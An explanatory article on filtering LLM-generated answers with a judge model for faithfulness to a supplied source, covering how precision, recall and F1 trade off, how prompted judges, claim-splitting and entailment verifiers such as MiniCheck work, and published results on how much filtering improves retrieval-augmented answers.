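# Using an LLM judge to filter generated answers for faithfulness to a source, and the trade-off between precision and recall

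## What faithfulness to a source means, and what a filter does

A large language model (LLM) can answer a question from what it learned in training or from a text supplied with the question. People who supply a text usually want the answer to rely only on it. *Grounding and Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Kenthapadi, Sameki and Taly, 2024) gives the example of a healthcare company whose chatbot should draw only on articles the company considers authoritative. Answers do not always stay within the text, and a common remedy is to have a second model, the judge, check whether the text supports each answer. A filter combines a judge with a rule for releasing or withholding each answer.

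The supplied text, or source context, reaches the model in several ways. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds relevant passages in a larger collection, the system adds them to the prompt, and the model writes its answer from them. In summarisation, the source context is the document that the model condenses. In document question answering, a user supplies a report and asks about it. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,719 requests about documents of up to 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), each with an instruction to use nothing outside the document. One is for the main findings of a study of late pregnancies, another for money-saving tips from a guide for students. Later that year, *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) reported results for fifteen models on the same requests. The best, Gemini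 2.5 Pro, scored 74.2%, so about a quarter of its responses either went beyond the document or failed to address the request.

### Faithfulness and truth

Suppose the source context is this short passage about a bridge in Scotland:

> The Forth Bridge opened on 4 March 1890. It carries two railway tracks across the Firth of Forth.

A user asks when the bridge opened and what it is for. Here are four possible answers:

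- "It opened in March 1890 and carries trains." This answer is faithful. The passage gives the date, and the trains follow from the tracks.
- "It opened in March 1980 and carries trains." The year contradicts the passage.
- "It opened in March 1890, three months late, and carries trains." The passage mentions no delay, so this answer adds an unsupported fact.
- "It opened in March 1890, to a design by John Fowler and Benjamin Baker, and carries trains." Fowler and Baker did design the bridge, but the passage does not mention them. The answer is true and still unfaithful.

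An answer is faithful if the source context states or implies every factual claim in it, whether or not those claims are true. If a misprint in the passage gave the year as 1880, the answer "1880" would be faithful but false. *FaithBench* (2024), a benchmark of errors in summaries, gives the example of a passage claiming that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that calls water odourless is a hallucination, even though water is odourless.

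*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how benchmarks define hallucination, sorts claims by whether the evidence supports them, contradicts them or leaves them undetermined. The claims about the delay and the two designers are both undetermined. A judge that sees only the passage cannot tell which is invented and which is true, so a faithfulness filter has to withhold both.

Contradictions in real data are often much smaller than a wrong century. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) had people mark the errors in nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied texts. In one case, the source recommends 3D ultrasounds between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and adds that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The response said the best pictures come between weeks 20 and 32. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection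 in RAG* (2026) describes a source in which an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew. The model wrote that it affected 100 passengers and 5 crew.

Researchers disagree about whether an answer that is true but unsupported by the source is a hallucination. Niu and colleagues count it as one, for instance when a response names a local officer whom the source does not name. They argue that models often get such details wrong, partly because their knowledge is out of date, and that developers of RAG systems usually forbid facts from outside the references. They also mark these passages separately so that others can count them differently. Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, object that many detection methods confuse factual correctness with faithfulness and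 label correct statements as hallucinations merely because the retrieved text does not support them. The objection holds for someone who wants to catch factual errors, but it has little force for an operator who has promised that every statement traces back to a document.

*RAGChecker* (2024), a set of measures for diagnosing RAG systems, distinguishes these cases. Its faithfulness score is the share of an answer's claims that appear in the retrieved text. It counts a claim as hallucination if the claim appears in neither the retrieved text nor a reference answer, and as "self-knowledge" if it appears only in the reference answer. The line about Fowler and Baker would thus be a hallucination under RAGTruth's rules, but self-knowledge under RAGChecker's if the reference answer named the two men. Usage was already loose in 2022, when *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*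 noted that some researchers measured "factuality" against the source, making it the same as faithfulness, while others measured it against the world. Kenthapadi and colleagues and both FACTS papers use "grounded" to mean roughly what "faithful" means here.

A long answer contains many claims, so anyone judging its faithfulness has to decide how many can lack support. Jacovi and colleagues count a whole response as inaccurate if even one informative claim lacks support, but they don't penalize remarks that need none. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) grades responses to legal questions less strictly. It classes a response as unsupported if the main conclusion lacks support, and as partially supported if only a secondary claim does. A filter has to turn such grades into a yes or a no, and some judges split the answer into claims before doing so.

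Faithfulness also doesn't ensure that an answer is useful. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a model that is asked why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and replies that the company faced challenges that affected its revenue. This reply is fully grounded but worthless, so they separately check whether a response addresses the request. Without such a check, a filter favours models whose answers make as few specific claims as possible.

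### What happens to a withheld answer

The simplest fallback is to replace a withheld answer with "I don't know". *Generate but Verify* (Filice, Haramaty and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of several fallbacks that an operator can attach to the same judge. In another, a small, cheap model answers most questions and a larger one takes over when the judge predicts an unfaithful answer. In a third, the model answers again from memory, without the retrieved passages. This gives up faithfulness to the source for a chance at a true answer, which can make sense when the search has returned nothing relevant.

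A system can also try again with the same source. Kenthapadi and colleagues describe "best-of-N" sampling, in which the model writes several responses and the system keeps the one best supported by the source, and revision, in which a model rewrites the response using the judge's feedback. Retrying may still not produce an acceptable response. Niu and colleagues took two responses to each of 450 inputs, from two models that hallucinated often, and looked for one with no detected hallucination. For 122 inputs, both responses contained detected hallucinations.

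Some systems pass hard cases to a person. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), when the judge is uncertain about an answer, it searches the web for evidence and tries again. If it is still uncertain, it flags the answer for human review. This judge checks whether answers to factual questions are true rather than whether they are faithful to a source, but the same routing would work for a faithfulness filter.

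Filters also clean datasets, where no user is waiting for a reply. *GRACE* (2026), a collection of reasoning about Canadian law, used a judge to score answers on how well they trace back to the text of the act, among other qualities, and dropped the items with low scores. The judge scored only a sample, and the items it didn't score stayed in. Cheng and colleagues had a critic model discard machine-written question-and-answer pairs whose answers the source documents did not strictly support. If a filter drops a good item from a dataset, the compiler has to make another, whereas a user who gets "I don't know" instead of a good answer goes without it.

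### Measuring a filter

A filter can go wrong in two ways. If it releases an unfaithful answer, that is a false acceptance. If it withholds a faithful one, that is a false rejection. Suppose a system writes 100 answers, 80 of them faithful, and the filter releases 76:

| | Released | Withheld | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 70 | 10 (false rejections) | 80 |
| Unfaithful | 6 (false acceptances) | 14 | 20 |
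| Total | 76 | 24 | 100 |

The natural comparison is with unfiltered output, that is, with releasing all 100 answers.

Precision is the share of released answers that are faithful. The filter raises it from 80% to 92% (70 of 76). Recall is the share of faithful answers that are released. Without the filter it is 100%, because every answer is released, and with the filter it falls to 87.5% (70 of 80). F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is closer to the lower of the two than an ordinary average would be. It rises from 0.889 to 0.897.

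So F1 has hardly changed, although the number of unfaithful answers that reach users has fallen from 20 to 6. The reason is easier to see in an equivalent form of the formula:

F1 = 2 × faithful answers released / (2 × faithful answers released + false acceptances + false rejections)

F1 is 160 / (160 + 20 + 0) for the unfiltered output and 140 / (140 + 6 + 10) for the filter. The filter has removed 14 false acceptances and created 10 false rejections, and F1 weights each equally. The formula does not count the 14 unfaithful answers that the filter rightly withheld. Had the filter let through 8 unfaithful answers instead of 6, F1 would have dropped to 0.886, below the unfiltered figure, with precision still at 90%. Whether equal weighting is fair depends on the use. Filice and colleagues point out that the harm of a wrong answer relative to a missing one differs from case to case, and a medical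 service and a trivia game would weigh the two very differently.

Balanced accuracy averages the share of faithful answers released (87.5%) and the share of unfaithful answers withheld (14 of 20, or 70%), which comes to 78.75%. Without a filter it is always 50%, because every faithful answer is released and no unfaithful answer is withheld. Unlike precision and F1, balanced accuracy does not depend on the base rate (the share of answers that are faithful before filtering), provided the two error rates stay the same.

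Filice and colleagues use a different denominator for recall: the number of questions for which the retrieved passages support some faithful answer, whether or not the model produced one. If there were 90 such questions in the example, recall would be 70 of 90, or 78%, and unfiltered output would score 89% instead of 100%. Recall defined this way falls when the model fails to write a faithful answer that the passages support, as well as when the filter removes one.

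### When the hallucination is the positive class

Precision and recall are defined relative to a "positive" class, the class the method is meant to find. Here, as in both FACTS papers, the positive class is faithful answers. Many papers on hallucination detection treat hallucinations as positive instead. Precision is then the share of flagged answers that are unfaithful (14 of 24 in the example), and recall is the share of unfaithful answers that the judge flags (14 of 20).

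| | Unfiltered, faithful = positive | Filtered, faithful = positive | Unfiltered, hallucination = positive | Filtered, hallucination = positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 80% | 92% | undefined (nothing flagged) | 58% |
| Recall | 100% | 87.5% | 0% | 70% |
| F1 | 0.889 | 0.897 | 0 | 0.636 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 78.75% | 50% | 78.75% |

The same filter on the same 100 answers looks almost useless by one F1 score and worthwhile by the other. Cheng and colleagues found a similar gap in real results when they compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, using their newer prompt, with human ratings of 320 responses. Its F1 was 84.5% with grounded responses as the positive class and 46.2% with ungrounded ones. They chose their judges by the average of the two scores, called macro-F1.

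Mistaking which class counts as positive can reverse the meaning of a result. Niu and colleagues, who count hallucinations as positive, report a precision of 46.9% and a recall of 97.9% for GPT-4-turbo as a judge. These figures describe an extremely strict filter. If 35% of the responses contained hallucinations, as in a test set of 2,675 responses that later researchers took from the same corpus, about 97% of the answers GPT-4-turbo released would be faithful, but it would release only about 40% of the faithful ones. A reader who took faithful answers as positive would instead conclude that the filter was lax, releasing nearly all the faithful answers along with a similar number of unfaithful ones.

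*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) also shows that judges with nearly equal balanced accuracy can make very different errors. On the 2,675 responses, two judges had almost the same balanced accuracy, about 82.7%. One of them, pplx, belongs to a class of cheap models that pick a verdict from a fixed list. It missed 31.5% of the hallucinations and wrongly flagged 3.2% of the faithful responses. The other, the general-purpose model gpt-6-sol, missed 5.9% and wrongly flagged 28.8%. Used as a filter, pplx would release nearly all the faithful responses with a precision of about 85%, while gpt-6-sol would release 71% of them with a precision of about 96%.

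### Where researchers disagree

Filtering does not look worthwhile in the 100-answer example if F1 is the only measure, but it does to someone responsible for the 14 errors it stopped. Much of the dispute over filtering comes from this difference in priorities. An operator who does filter still has to decide how strict to be and which model should judge, and two reasonable choices can differ widely, as pplx and gpt-6-sol do. Researchers also disagree about whether judges' mistakes are systematic, in which case better instructions or training might correct them, or closer to noise. All these figures also depend on the human labels being correct, which is in doubt. The re-annotation in *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* differs from RAGTruth's labels in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of those the original annotators had marked no hallucination.

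## How a judge decides whether an answer is supported

Most judges follow one of three designs. In the first, a prompted language model reads the source and the answer and gives a single verdict. In the second, the model splits the answer into claims and checks each one. In the third, a smaller entailment model, trained only to tell whether one text follows from another, scores the answer against each passage. Systems often combine these designs, and much of the difference in their strictness comes from the wording of the prompt and the rule for combining verdicts on separate claims.

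### One verdict on the whole answer

The simplest judge is a general-purpose model with a short prompt. Jacovi and colleagues tested one for the FACTS Grounding benchmark. The model receives the user's question, the document and the response, and must write "Accurate" if the response agrees with the document, or "Inaccurate" if it contradicts the document or can't be verified from it. The prompt ends with "Let's think step-by-step", so the model reasons in writing before it decides. Other prompts ask for a grade, such as the one in *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025), which defines groundedness as how well the context supports a summary and has the model rate it with a whole number from 1 to 5.

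Such prompts don't specify how closely the model should check the response. Jacovi and colleagues also wrote prompts that require it to check each sentence. In one, the model copies each sentence of the response, labels it accurate or inaccurate, and then gives a final verdict, which must be "Inaccurate" if any sentence is. In another, it labels each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or "no_rad", which covers greetings, opinions and other sentences that need no support. A sentence counts as supported only if the model can quote an excerpt from the document that fully entails it, and the model may not use world knowledge unless it is trivial. The most demanding version adds a second check, in which the model sees only a sentence and its excerpt and answers yes or no to whether the excerpt supports the sentence.

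The verdicts were compared with human labels on 402 responses. Each cell below gives the false acceptance rate, then the false rejection rate.

| Prompt | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| One verdict on the whole response | 73% / 7% | 95% / 4% | 94% / 1% |
| Sentence labels, then a verdict | 45% / 11% | 87% / 1% | 87% / 3% |
| Sentence labels with excerpts | 34% / 35% | 56% / 5% | 32% / 17% |
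| The same, with a second check | 26% / 49% | 37% / 21% | 18% / 39% |

With the plain prompt, Gemini and GPT-4o accepted nearly everything, so filtering with either would have removed very little. The excerpt prompt did much better, but part of its effect came from its tone. A milder version, without the instruction to be very strict, gave GPT-4o rates of 53% and 12%. The exact rates are rough because only about 60 of the responses were unfaithful, but all three models accepted fewer unfaithful responses with each step down the table. By macro-F1, the excerpt prompt without the second check was best for Gemini and GPT-4o, while the plainer sentence labels were best for Claude. These models date from 2024, and Cheng and colleagues have since replaced them with newer judges.

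### Splitting the answer into claims

Going sentence by sentence still leaves sentences that are partly right. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, had people check biographies written by language models against Wikipedia, and found that 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts. They therefore made the unit of checking an "atomic fact", a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The biographies ran to between 110 and 155 words on average and contained between 26 and 41 such facts, depending on the model. The score of a response y is

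f(y) = atomic facts in y that the knowledge source supports / all atomic facts in y

and a model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the responses in which it did not decline to answer.

The definition assumes that nobody could dispute whether the source supports a given fact, that every fact matters equally, and that the source does not contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies and Wikipedia because they come reasonably close to meeting these assumptions, but a set of retrieved web pages may not. Human checking cost $4 per biography, so they also built an automatic version, which estimated a model's FActScore with an error of less than 2%. Because FActScore is an average over many biographies, wrong acceptances and wrong rejections of single facts can cancel out, so an operator cannot infer from that error how often the method would be right about a particular answer.

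Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, applied the same idea to retrieval-augmented generation, with two prompts. In the first, the model receives the question and the answer and writes one or more statements for each sentence of the answer. In the second, it receives the retrieved context and the list of statements, and gives a brief explanation and a yes or no for each. The faithfulness score is

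F = |V| / |S|

where |S| is the number of statements and |V| the number that the model judged supported. The answer "It opened in March 1890, three months late, and carries trains" yields three statements, of which the passage about the Forth Bridge supports two, so F is 0.67.

To test the score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT suggest a question about each of 50 Wikipedia pages and answer it twice, once with the page's introduction and once without it. Human annotators chose the more faithful answer in each pair. Ragas scores matched their choices 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT rated each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10. This favours splitting answers into statements, but telling an answer written from a page from one written without it is easier than deciding whether a single answer contains an error.

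Judges that check claims also differ in what they accept as support. In the prompt from *RankJudge* (2026), a reasonable inference from several statements counts as grounded even if no sentence in the source states it. Under the excerpt prompt from Jacovi and colleagues, a sentence is unsupported unless the document contains "straightforward, indisputable evidence" for it. These two judges could well give different verdicts on "carries trains", which the passage only implies. DeepEval, a toolkit for testing LLM systems, is much laxer. Its faithfulness score counts a claim as faithful unless the context contradicts it. In *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), answers based on retrieved passages scored about 0.90 on this measure, while answers written with no passages scored 0.978 because there was nothing for them to contradict. A filter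 with this rule would let through both the invented delay and the names of the bridge's designers.

### Scoring with an entailment model

An entailment model takes two texts, a premise and a hypothesis, and estimates whether the hypothesis follows from the premise, contradicts it or does neither. To detect hallucinations, as Cherif (2026), in *HalluScan*, describes, the source serves as the premise and each claim as a hypothesis, and the probability of entailment measures the support. When there are several passages, the usual rule is to keep the best score. In the notation of *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a family of small verifiers, M(D, c) is the model's score for claim c against document D, and

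score(c) = the highest M(D, c) over all the documents D

A claim whose score exceeds a threshold, normally 0.5, counts as supported. A contradicted claim and an undetermined one both count as unsupported.

Taking the highest score makes sense because a search may return ten passages when only one contains the fact, and the other nine should not count against the claim. But a claim that draws on two passages may not be fully supported by either. Suppose one passage gives the opening date of the Forth Bridge and another mentions its tracks. The claim "It opened in March 1890 and carries trains" fails against both, although each half would pass by itself. *MiniCheck* assumes that one document is enough for each supported claim. Joining the documents would remove this assumption, but the paper's datasets did not require it. Taking the highest score also gives the model more chances to accept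 an unsupported claim. If it accepts such a claim against 2% of passages, and the errors are independent, the claim has an 18% chance of passing against at least one of ten.

Some systems use a cruder measure. In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), the score of a claim depends on how similar the claim and the question are to a retrieved document:

R(c) = the highest value of sim(x, d) × sim(c, d) over all documents d, or 0 if that value is negative

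Here x is the question, and sim compares numerical representations of the two texts. The system drops individual claims that score below a threshold, which it sets from examples labelled by an LLM. The weakness is that similar texts can contradict each other. For example, "It opened in March 1980" closely resembles the sentence that contradicts it.

### How synthetic data made a small verifier possible

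Entailment models were an obvious choice for checking LLM output because they are small and fast, but before 2024 their training data did not fit the task well. *MiniCheck* gives the example of a one-sentence summary of a television interview. According to the summary, some airlines say they cannot control things like the weather or labour disputes, and experts disagree. In the interview, the expert agrees about the weather and disagrees only about labour. To detect the error, a model has to treat the sentence as four separate facts and combine remarks from different speakers. Standard entailment datasets contained few such cases, and researchers mostly reserved the datasets of real LLM errors for testing.

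The solution was to have GPT-4 generate hard cases. One procedure starts from a human-written claim. GPT-3.5 splits it into atomic facts, and for each fact GPT-4 writes two sentences that support the fact only when read together. GPT-4 then writes a document that conveys all these sentences, which gives a supported example. To get an unsupported example, it writes the document again without one of the sentences, and a further check confirms that the fact no longer follows. The two documents are about the same things, so topic and vocabulary help little in telling them apart.

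The other procedure starts with a real document cut into three chunks. GPT-4 summarises each chunk in a sentence. The researchers then remove the chunk's sentences one at a time and record whether each fact in the summary still follows from the remaining text. They also pair each summary with the other two chunks, which may happen to support some of its facts.

Together the procedures yielded 14,000 synthetic examples. The team added 21,000 examples from an older entailment dataset and trained MiniCheck-FT5, a model with 770 million parameters. It reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 75.3% for GPT-4, at less than a four-hundredth of the cost. Without the synthetic examples, it reached only 59.9%. Three members of the team checked 80 of the synthetic examples and found that about a fifth of the labels were wrong or disputable.

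Those accuracies come from LLM-AggreFact, a benchmark that *MiniCheck* assembled from ten existing datasets. Each item has a document, a claim (usually one sentence) and a human label. The claims come from summaries of news articles, interviews and meetings, from answers by LLMs and search engines, and from Wikipedia sentences with their cited pages. The test set has about 13,000 items, some of which later researchers relabelled. Accuracy varied widely across the datasets. GPT-4 scored 87.8% on one and 59.2% on ExpertQA, where no model scored above 60%.

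### Turning a verdict into a number

An operator who wants to make the filter stricter or laxer needs the judge to produce a score, not just a yes or no. There are several ways to get one.

One is to use token probabilities. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so if the prompt calls for "Yes" or "No", the score can be

P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

The score can be based on the probability the judge assigns to "Yes". An answer then scores about 0.5 if the judge barely favours "Yes" and nearly 1 if it is confident, although the judge writes the same word in both cases. This requires access to the probabilities, which Es and colleagues could not get from ChatGPT or GPT-4 in 2023. The judge can instead state a number, which works with any model. Zhang (2026), in *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels*, had judges return a score with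 each verdict. Stated numbers are coarse, however, and Es and colleagues had to break ties at random when they used a 0-to-10 scale.

The share of supported claims is also a score, though for an answer with three claims it can take only four values. It is undefined for answers that make no claims, such as "I don't know", so the operator needs a separate rule for them.

These numbers mean little until someone has compared them with labelled examples. Cherif found that an LLM judge gave higher hallucination scores to correct answers than to incorrect ones when small models had written the answers. *SIRIN* (Parchiev, Filimonov and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for comparing hallucination detectors, chose each detector's threshold to maximise F1 on training examples, which can make a poor detector look good. On RAGTruth responses that describe structured data, a trained entailment-type model had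 an F1 of 78.3% but an AUROC of only 49.0%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen hallucinated response gets a higher hallucination score than a randomly chosen faithful one, so guessing gives 50%. With hallucinations as the positive class, a judge that flags every response has an F1 of 78% if about 64% of responses contain a hallucination.

The effect of changing the threshold depends on how the scores are spread. *MiniCheck* reports that most verifiers give scores close to 0 or 1, so small changes alter few verdicts. Choosing a separate threshold for each dataset raised the average balanced accuracy of MiniCheck-FT5 only from 74.7% to 75.1%, but raised the average for SummaC-CV, an older entailment system, from 62.1% to 71.3%.

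### Combining the claims

After checking each claim, a filter has to decide whether to release the answer. The definition of faithfulness suggests releasing it only if every claim passes, but then even a low error rate per claim can make the filter withhold many faithful answers. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims, each independently of the others. A faithful answer with ten claims passes with probability 0.97^10, or 74%, so the filter withholds 26% of such answers. It would withhold between 55% and 71% of faithful answers with as many facts as the biographies in Min and colleagues' study. For the filter to withhold only 5% of faithful ten-claim answers, the judge could wrongly reject only about one supported claim in 200.

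The problem occurs even within a single sentence. *Averaging Bias* (2026) applies the strict rule to 4,903 summary sentences, which contain an average of 4.7 subclaims each. At the same 3% error rate, the rule would reject about 13% of faithful sentences with that many subclaims.

Assuming that the judge's errors are independent gives a pessimistic estimate of how many faithful answers the filter withholds. If one confusing passage makes the judge wrongly reject four claims in the same answer, the filter loses one faithful answer, rather than the four it would lose if those errors fell in different answers. If the judge always rejected either all the claims in a faithful answer or none, the filter would withhold only 3% of faithful answers.

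The alternative is to release an answer when the share of supported claims is high enough, but this lets some unsupported claims through. An answer with nine supported claims and one invented one has a true score of 0.9, so a filter that requires 0.9 releases it even if the judge makes no mistakes. The table compares the rules for an answer with ten claims, assuming the judge wrongly rejects 3% of supported claims and catches 80% of unsupported ones.

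| Rule | Faithful answers withheld | Answers with one unsupported claim released |
|---|---|---|
| All ten claims must pass | 26% | 15% |
| At least nine must pass | 3% | 80% |
| At least eight must pass | 0.3% | 98% |

Accepting answers with one failed claim nearly eliminates false rejections, but it also lets through most of the answers that the filter is meant to stop. The strict rule, which allows no failed claims, releases 15% of the answers that contain an unsupported claim. It would release 20% if the judge never rejected a supported claim. The rate is lower because the judge sometimes misses the unsupported claim but wrongly rejects a supported one in the same answer, so the filter stops the answer by luck.

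Min and colleagues object to the strict rule because it gives a score of zero both to a biography that is two-thirds right and to one that is 10% right. This is a good reason to use an average when comparing models, but a weaker one when deciding whether to show a user an answer that contains an error.

Other rules fall between the two. *CREDENCE* (2026) describes a majority vote over the claims, under which an answer with four invented claims in ten would pass. For scientific statements, it instead marks the whole statement as refuted if any claim is refuted, and as uncertain if any claim is uncertain and none is refuted. A filter could withhold refuted answers and send uncertain ones to a person. It could also weight claims by importance, but this may not change much. In *Factcheck-Bench* (Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues, 2023), annotators rated only 32 of 678 claims from ChatGPT's answers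 as unimportant.

### How splitting changes verdicts

A claim can lose its meaning when it is taken out of its sentence. Wang and colleagues discuss a response in which Canada "is a constitutional monarchy, and as such, it does not have a king". A careless split produces the claim "It does not have a king", which nobody can check without knowing what "it" refers to. Replacing the pronoun helps, but the split still drops "as such", which presents the second fact as following from the first. An answer could therefore pass because each of its facts is supported, even though it connects them wrongly.

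Current splitters make such mistakes fairly rarely. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 responses. One claim misstated the response, and 13 (3.2%) made no sense without the surrounding text. *VetScore* (2026) reports problems in 11 of 120 passages from answers about animal health, including five slight changes of meaning and three incomplete splits. Correcting them changed the average score over the 120 passages by only 0.006. Such mistakes matter more under the strict rule, where one garbled claim is enough to withhold a faithful answer.

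When an answer isn't fully split into separate claims, the judge makes the opposite error and accepts claims the source doesn't support. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), the judge repeatedly accepted statements with several parts when the evidence covered only some of them.

There is only weak evidence that rewriting each claim to make sense on its own helps the judge. In a test reported in *MiniCheck*, GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven datasets, changing between 11% and 57% of them depending on the dataset. GPT-4's average accuracy as a judge stayed the same, and that of MiniCheck-FT5 fell by 0.6 points. *The Warrant Gap* (2026) instead splits a claim to find the relevant evidence, then scores that evidence against the whole claim.

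Claims have no agreed size either. Wang and colleagues call "atomic" subjective, since the sentence about Canada could count as one claim or two. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) builds on earlier findings that the benefit of splitting varies with the length of the text and the strength of the verifier. It uses the verifier's confidence, which closely tracked the verifier's accuracy, to guide how finely it splits the text.

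Some sentences need no support. Wang and colleagues found that 34 of the 311 sentences in their data made no factual statement, and *DecMetrics* (2025) warns that checking examples and hypothetical cases as if they were facts penalises answers unfairly. A strict filter with no label for such sentences could withhold a faithful answer because it contains "Enjoy your fruit!", the example Jacovi and colleagues use in their prompt. Exempting such sentences is also risky, because a judge may skip an invented fact phrased as an opinion or a hedge.

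Controlled comparisons have produced mixed results on whether splitting claims into separate facts makes verdicts more accurate overall. On LLM-AggreFact, *MiniCheck* compared judging each claim whole with judging the two to four facts in it separately, where every fact had to pass for the claim to pass. Splitting raised GPT-4's balanced accuracy by 0.3 points but lowered MiniCheck-FT5's by 1.4. It also doubled the cost of using GPT-4.

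Zhang changed only the judge's instructions, keeping the model and inputs fixed. The judge either split the answer into claims or assessed it as a whole against a list of criteria. On one dataset, where the wrong answers were common misconceptions that contradicted the reference text, the claim-splitting judges were right 96% to 98% of the time and the whole-answer judges 93% to 97%, with a clear difference for two of the four models. On another dataset, splitting did worse by 7 to 16 points, mainly because the labels penalised incomplete answers, and a list of an answer's claims does not show what is missing. The result on misconceptions is the relevant one for a faithfulness filter, because an incomplete answer can still be faithful. However, it provides little evidence about false rejections, because all the supported answers were word-for-word copies of the reference.

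Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute the conflicting results partly to the evidence supplied with each claim. They split 399 rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims and had people mark the sentences in news articles that bore on each one. Splitting clearly helped when each sub-claim came with its own sentences. When every sub-claim came with the same full set of evidence, splitting did not help and often did harm, and two other datasets showed the same pattern. Many faithfulness judges also check each claim against everything the search returned. The benefit of splitting in a working filter is probably smaller than in this study, because the task was to decide whether rumours were true and, in the most favourable test, the model also received the correct label for every sub-claim.

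The size of the text being split may account for much of the remaining disagreement. Jacovi and colleagues started from long responses, and checking them sentence by sentence, with excerpts, raised GPT-4o's balanced accuracy from 53% to 75%. Most items in LLM-AggreFact are already single sentences, and splitting them further brought no consistent gain. An operator with long answers therefore has good reason to check them sentence by sentence, but much less reason to split the sentences further.

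## The case for filtering: answers that pass a check are more often faithful

Filtering with a judge is worthwhile only if the answers that pass are faithful more often than unfiltered answers. Filice and colleagues tested this with six language models on about 11,000 questions. Filtering raised every model's F1 by 1.4 to 4.8 points, depending on the model and prompt. When the system also replaced the withheld answers, accuracy rose by up to 10 points on one of the three question sets and hardly at all on the other two.

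### Recall in two parts

In this study, recall is the share of answerable questions that get a released, faithful answer. A question is answerable if the passages support some answer to it.

Suppose a system answers 100 questions, 80 of them answerable, and the model answers 60 of those faithfully. The judge releases 54 of the 60, along with 8 unfaithful answers. Recall then splits into two factors:

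recall = (faithful answers released / faithful answers written) × (faithful answers written / answerable questions)

= 54/60 × 60/80 = 0.90 × 0.75 = 0.675

The first factor is the judge's recall and the second is the generator's. Even with a perfect judge, recall here would be 75%, because filtering cannot add the 20 faithful answers that the model did not generate.

| | Unfiltered | Filtered |
|---|---|---|
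| Answers released | 100 | 62 |
| Faithful among them | 60 | 54 |
| Precision | 60% | 87% |
| Recall | 75% | 67.5% |
| F1 | 0.667 | 0.761 |

These F1 scores are not comparable with scores based on ordinary recall. With ordinary recall, F1 would be 0.750 without the filter and 0.885 with it. The recall used here has a larger denominator, which makes the test a little harder for a filter.

### The test

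All the questions ask for a single fact. Natural Questions consists of real queries, with passages from Wikipedia. NoMIRACL also uses real queries and was designed to test whether models abstain when retrieval fails. In both datasets, a little over 80% of the questions are answerable. BioASQ covers biomedicine. The researchers used each of its questions twice, once with only irrelevant passages and once with one of those passages replaced by a relevant one, so the passages lack support for an answer in half the cases.

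The models, all from 2024, were two sizes of Falcon 3, three sizes of Llama 3, and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each answered with a plain prompt and with a reasoning prompt called InstructRAG, which includes two worked examples and an instruction to explain how the documents lead to the answer. InstructRAG also includes an instruction to use the model's own knowledge if the documents don't help, which encouraged some of the unsupported answers that the judge caught.

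An entailment model with fewer than a billion parameters judged the answers from the four smaller models. It scored the statement "The answer to the question ... is ..." against each passage, and the highest score counted. The two largest models judged their own answers.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, not a person, graded the answers by comparing each one with a reference answer. An answer counted as faithful if it matched the reference and the passages supported the reference. This is a reasonable shortcut for questions with one correct answer, but it marks an answer as unfaithful when the answer accurately repeats a mistake in a passage. For Natural Questions, the researchers counted a passage as support if it contained the words of the answer or if another entailment model approved it. An entailment judge could share some of that model's errors and so appear more accurate than it is, but the researchers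 checked these labels by hand and found them nearly perfect.

The table gives F1 on a scale of 0 to 100, averaged over the three question sets. "Passages checked" refers to a filter that runs before the model answers.

| Model | Plain: unfiltered | Plain: passages checked | Plain: answer checked | Reasoning: unfiltered | Reasoning: passages checked | Reasoning: answer checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
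| Falcon 3B | 56.4 | 56.5 | 59.6 | 61.8 | 61.8 | 63.7 |
| Falcon 10B | 63.8 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 66.2 | 67.4 | 67.6 |
| Llama 3B | 37.0 | 37.5 | 41.6 | 56.7 | 56.9 | 59.0 |
| Llama 8B | 58.5 | 59.4 | 61.4 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 64.5 |
| Llama 70B | 65.8 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 66.4 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
| Qwen 72B | 67.7 | 68.4 | 71.4 | 67.7 | 68.3 | 72.5 |

Changing the prompt helped Llama 3B far more than adding a judge did. For the two largest models, changing the prompt made almost no difference, while adding a judge gained about four points.

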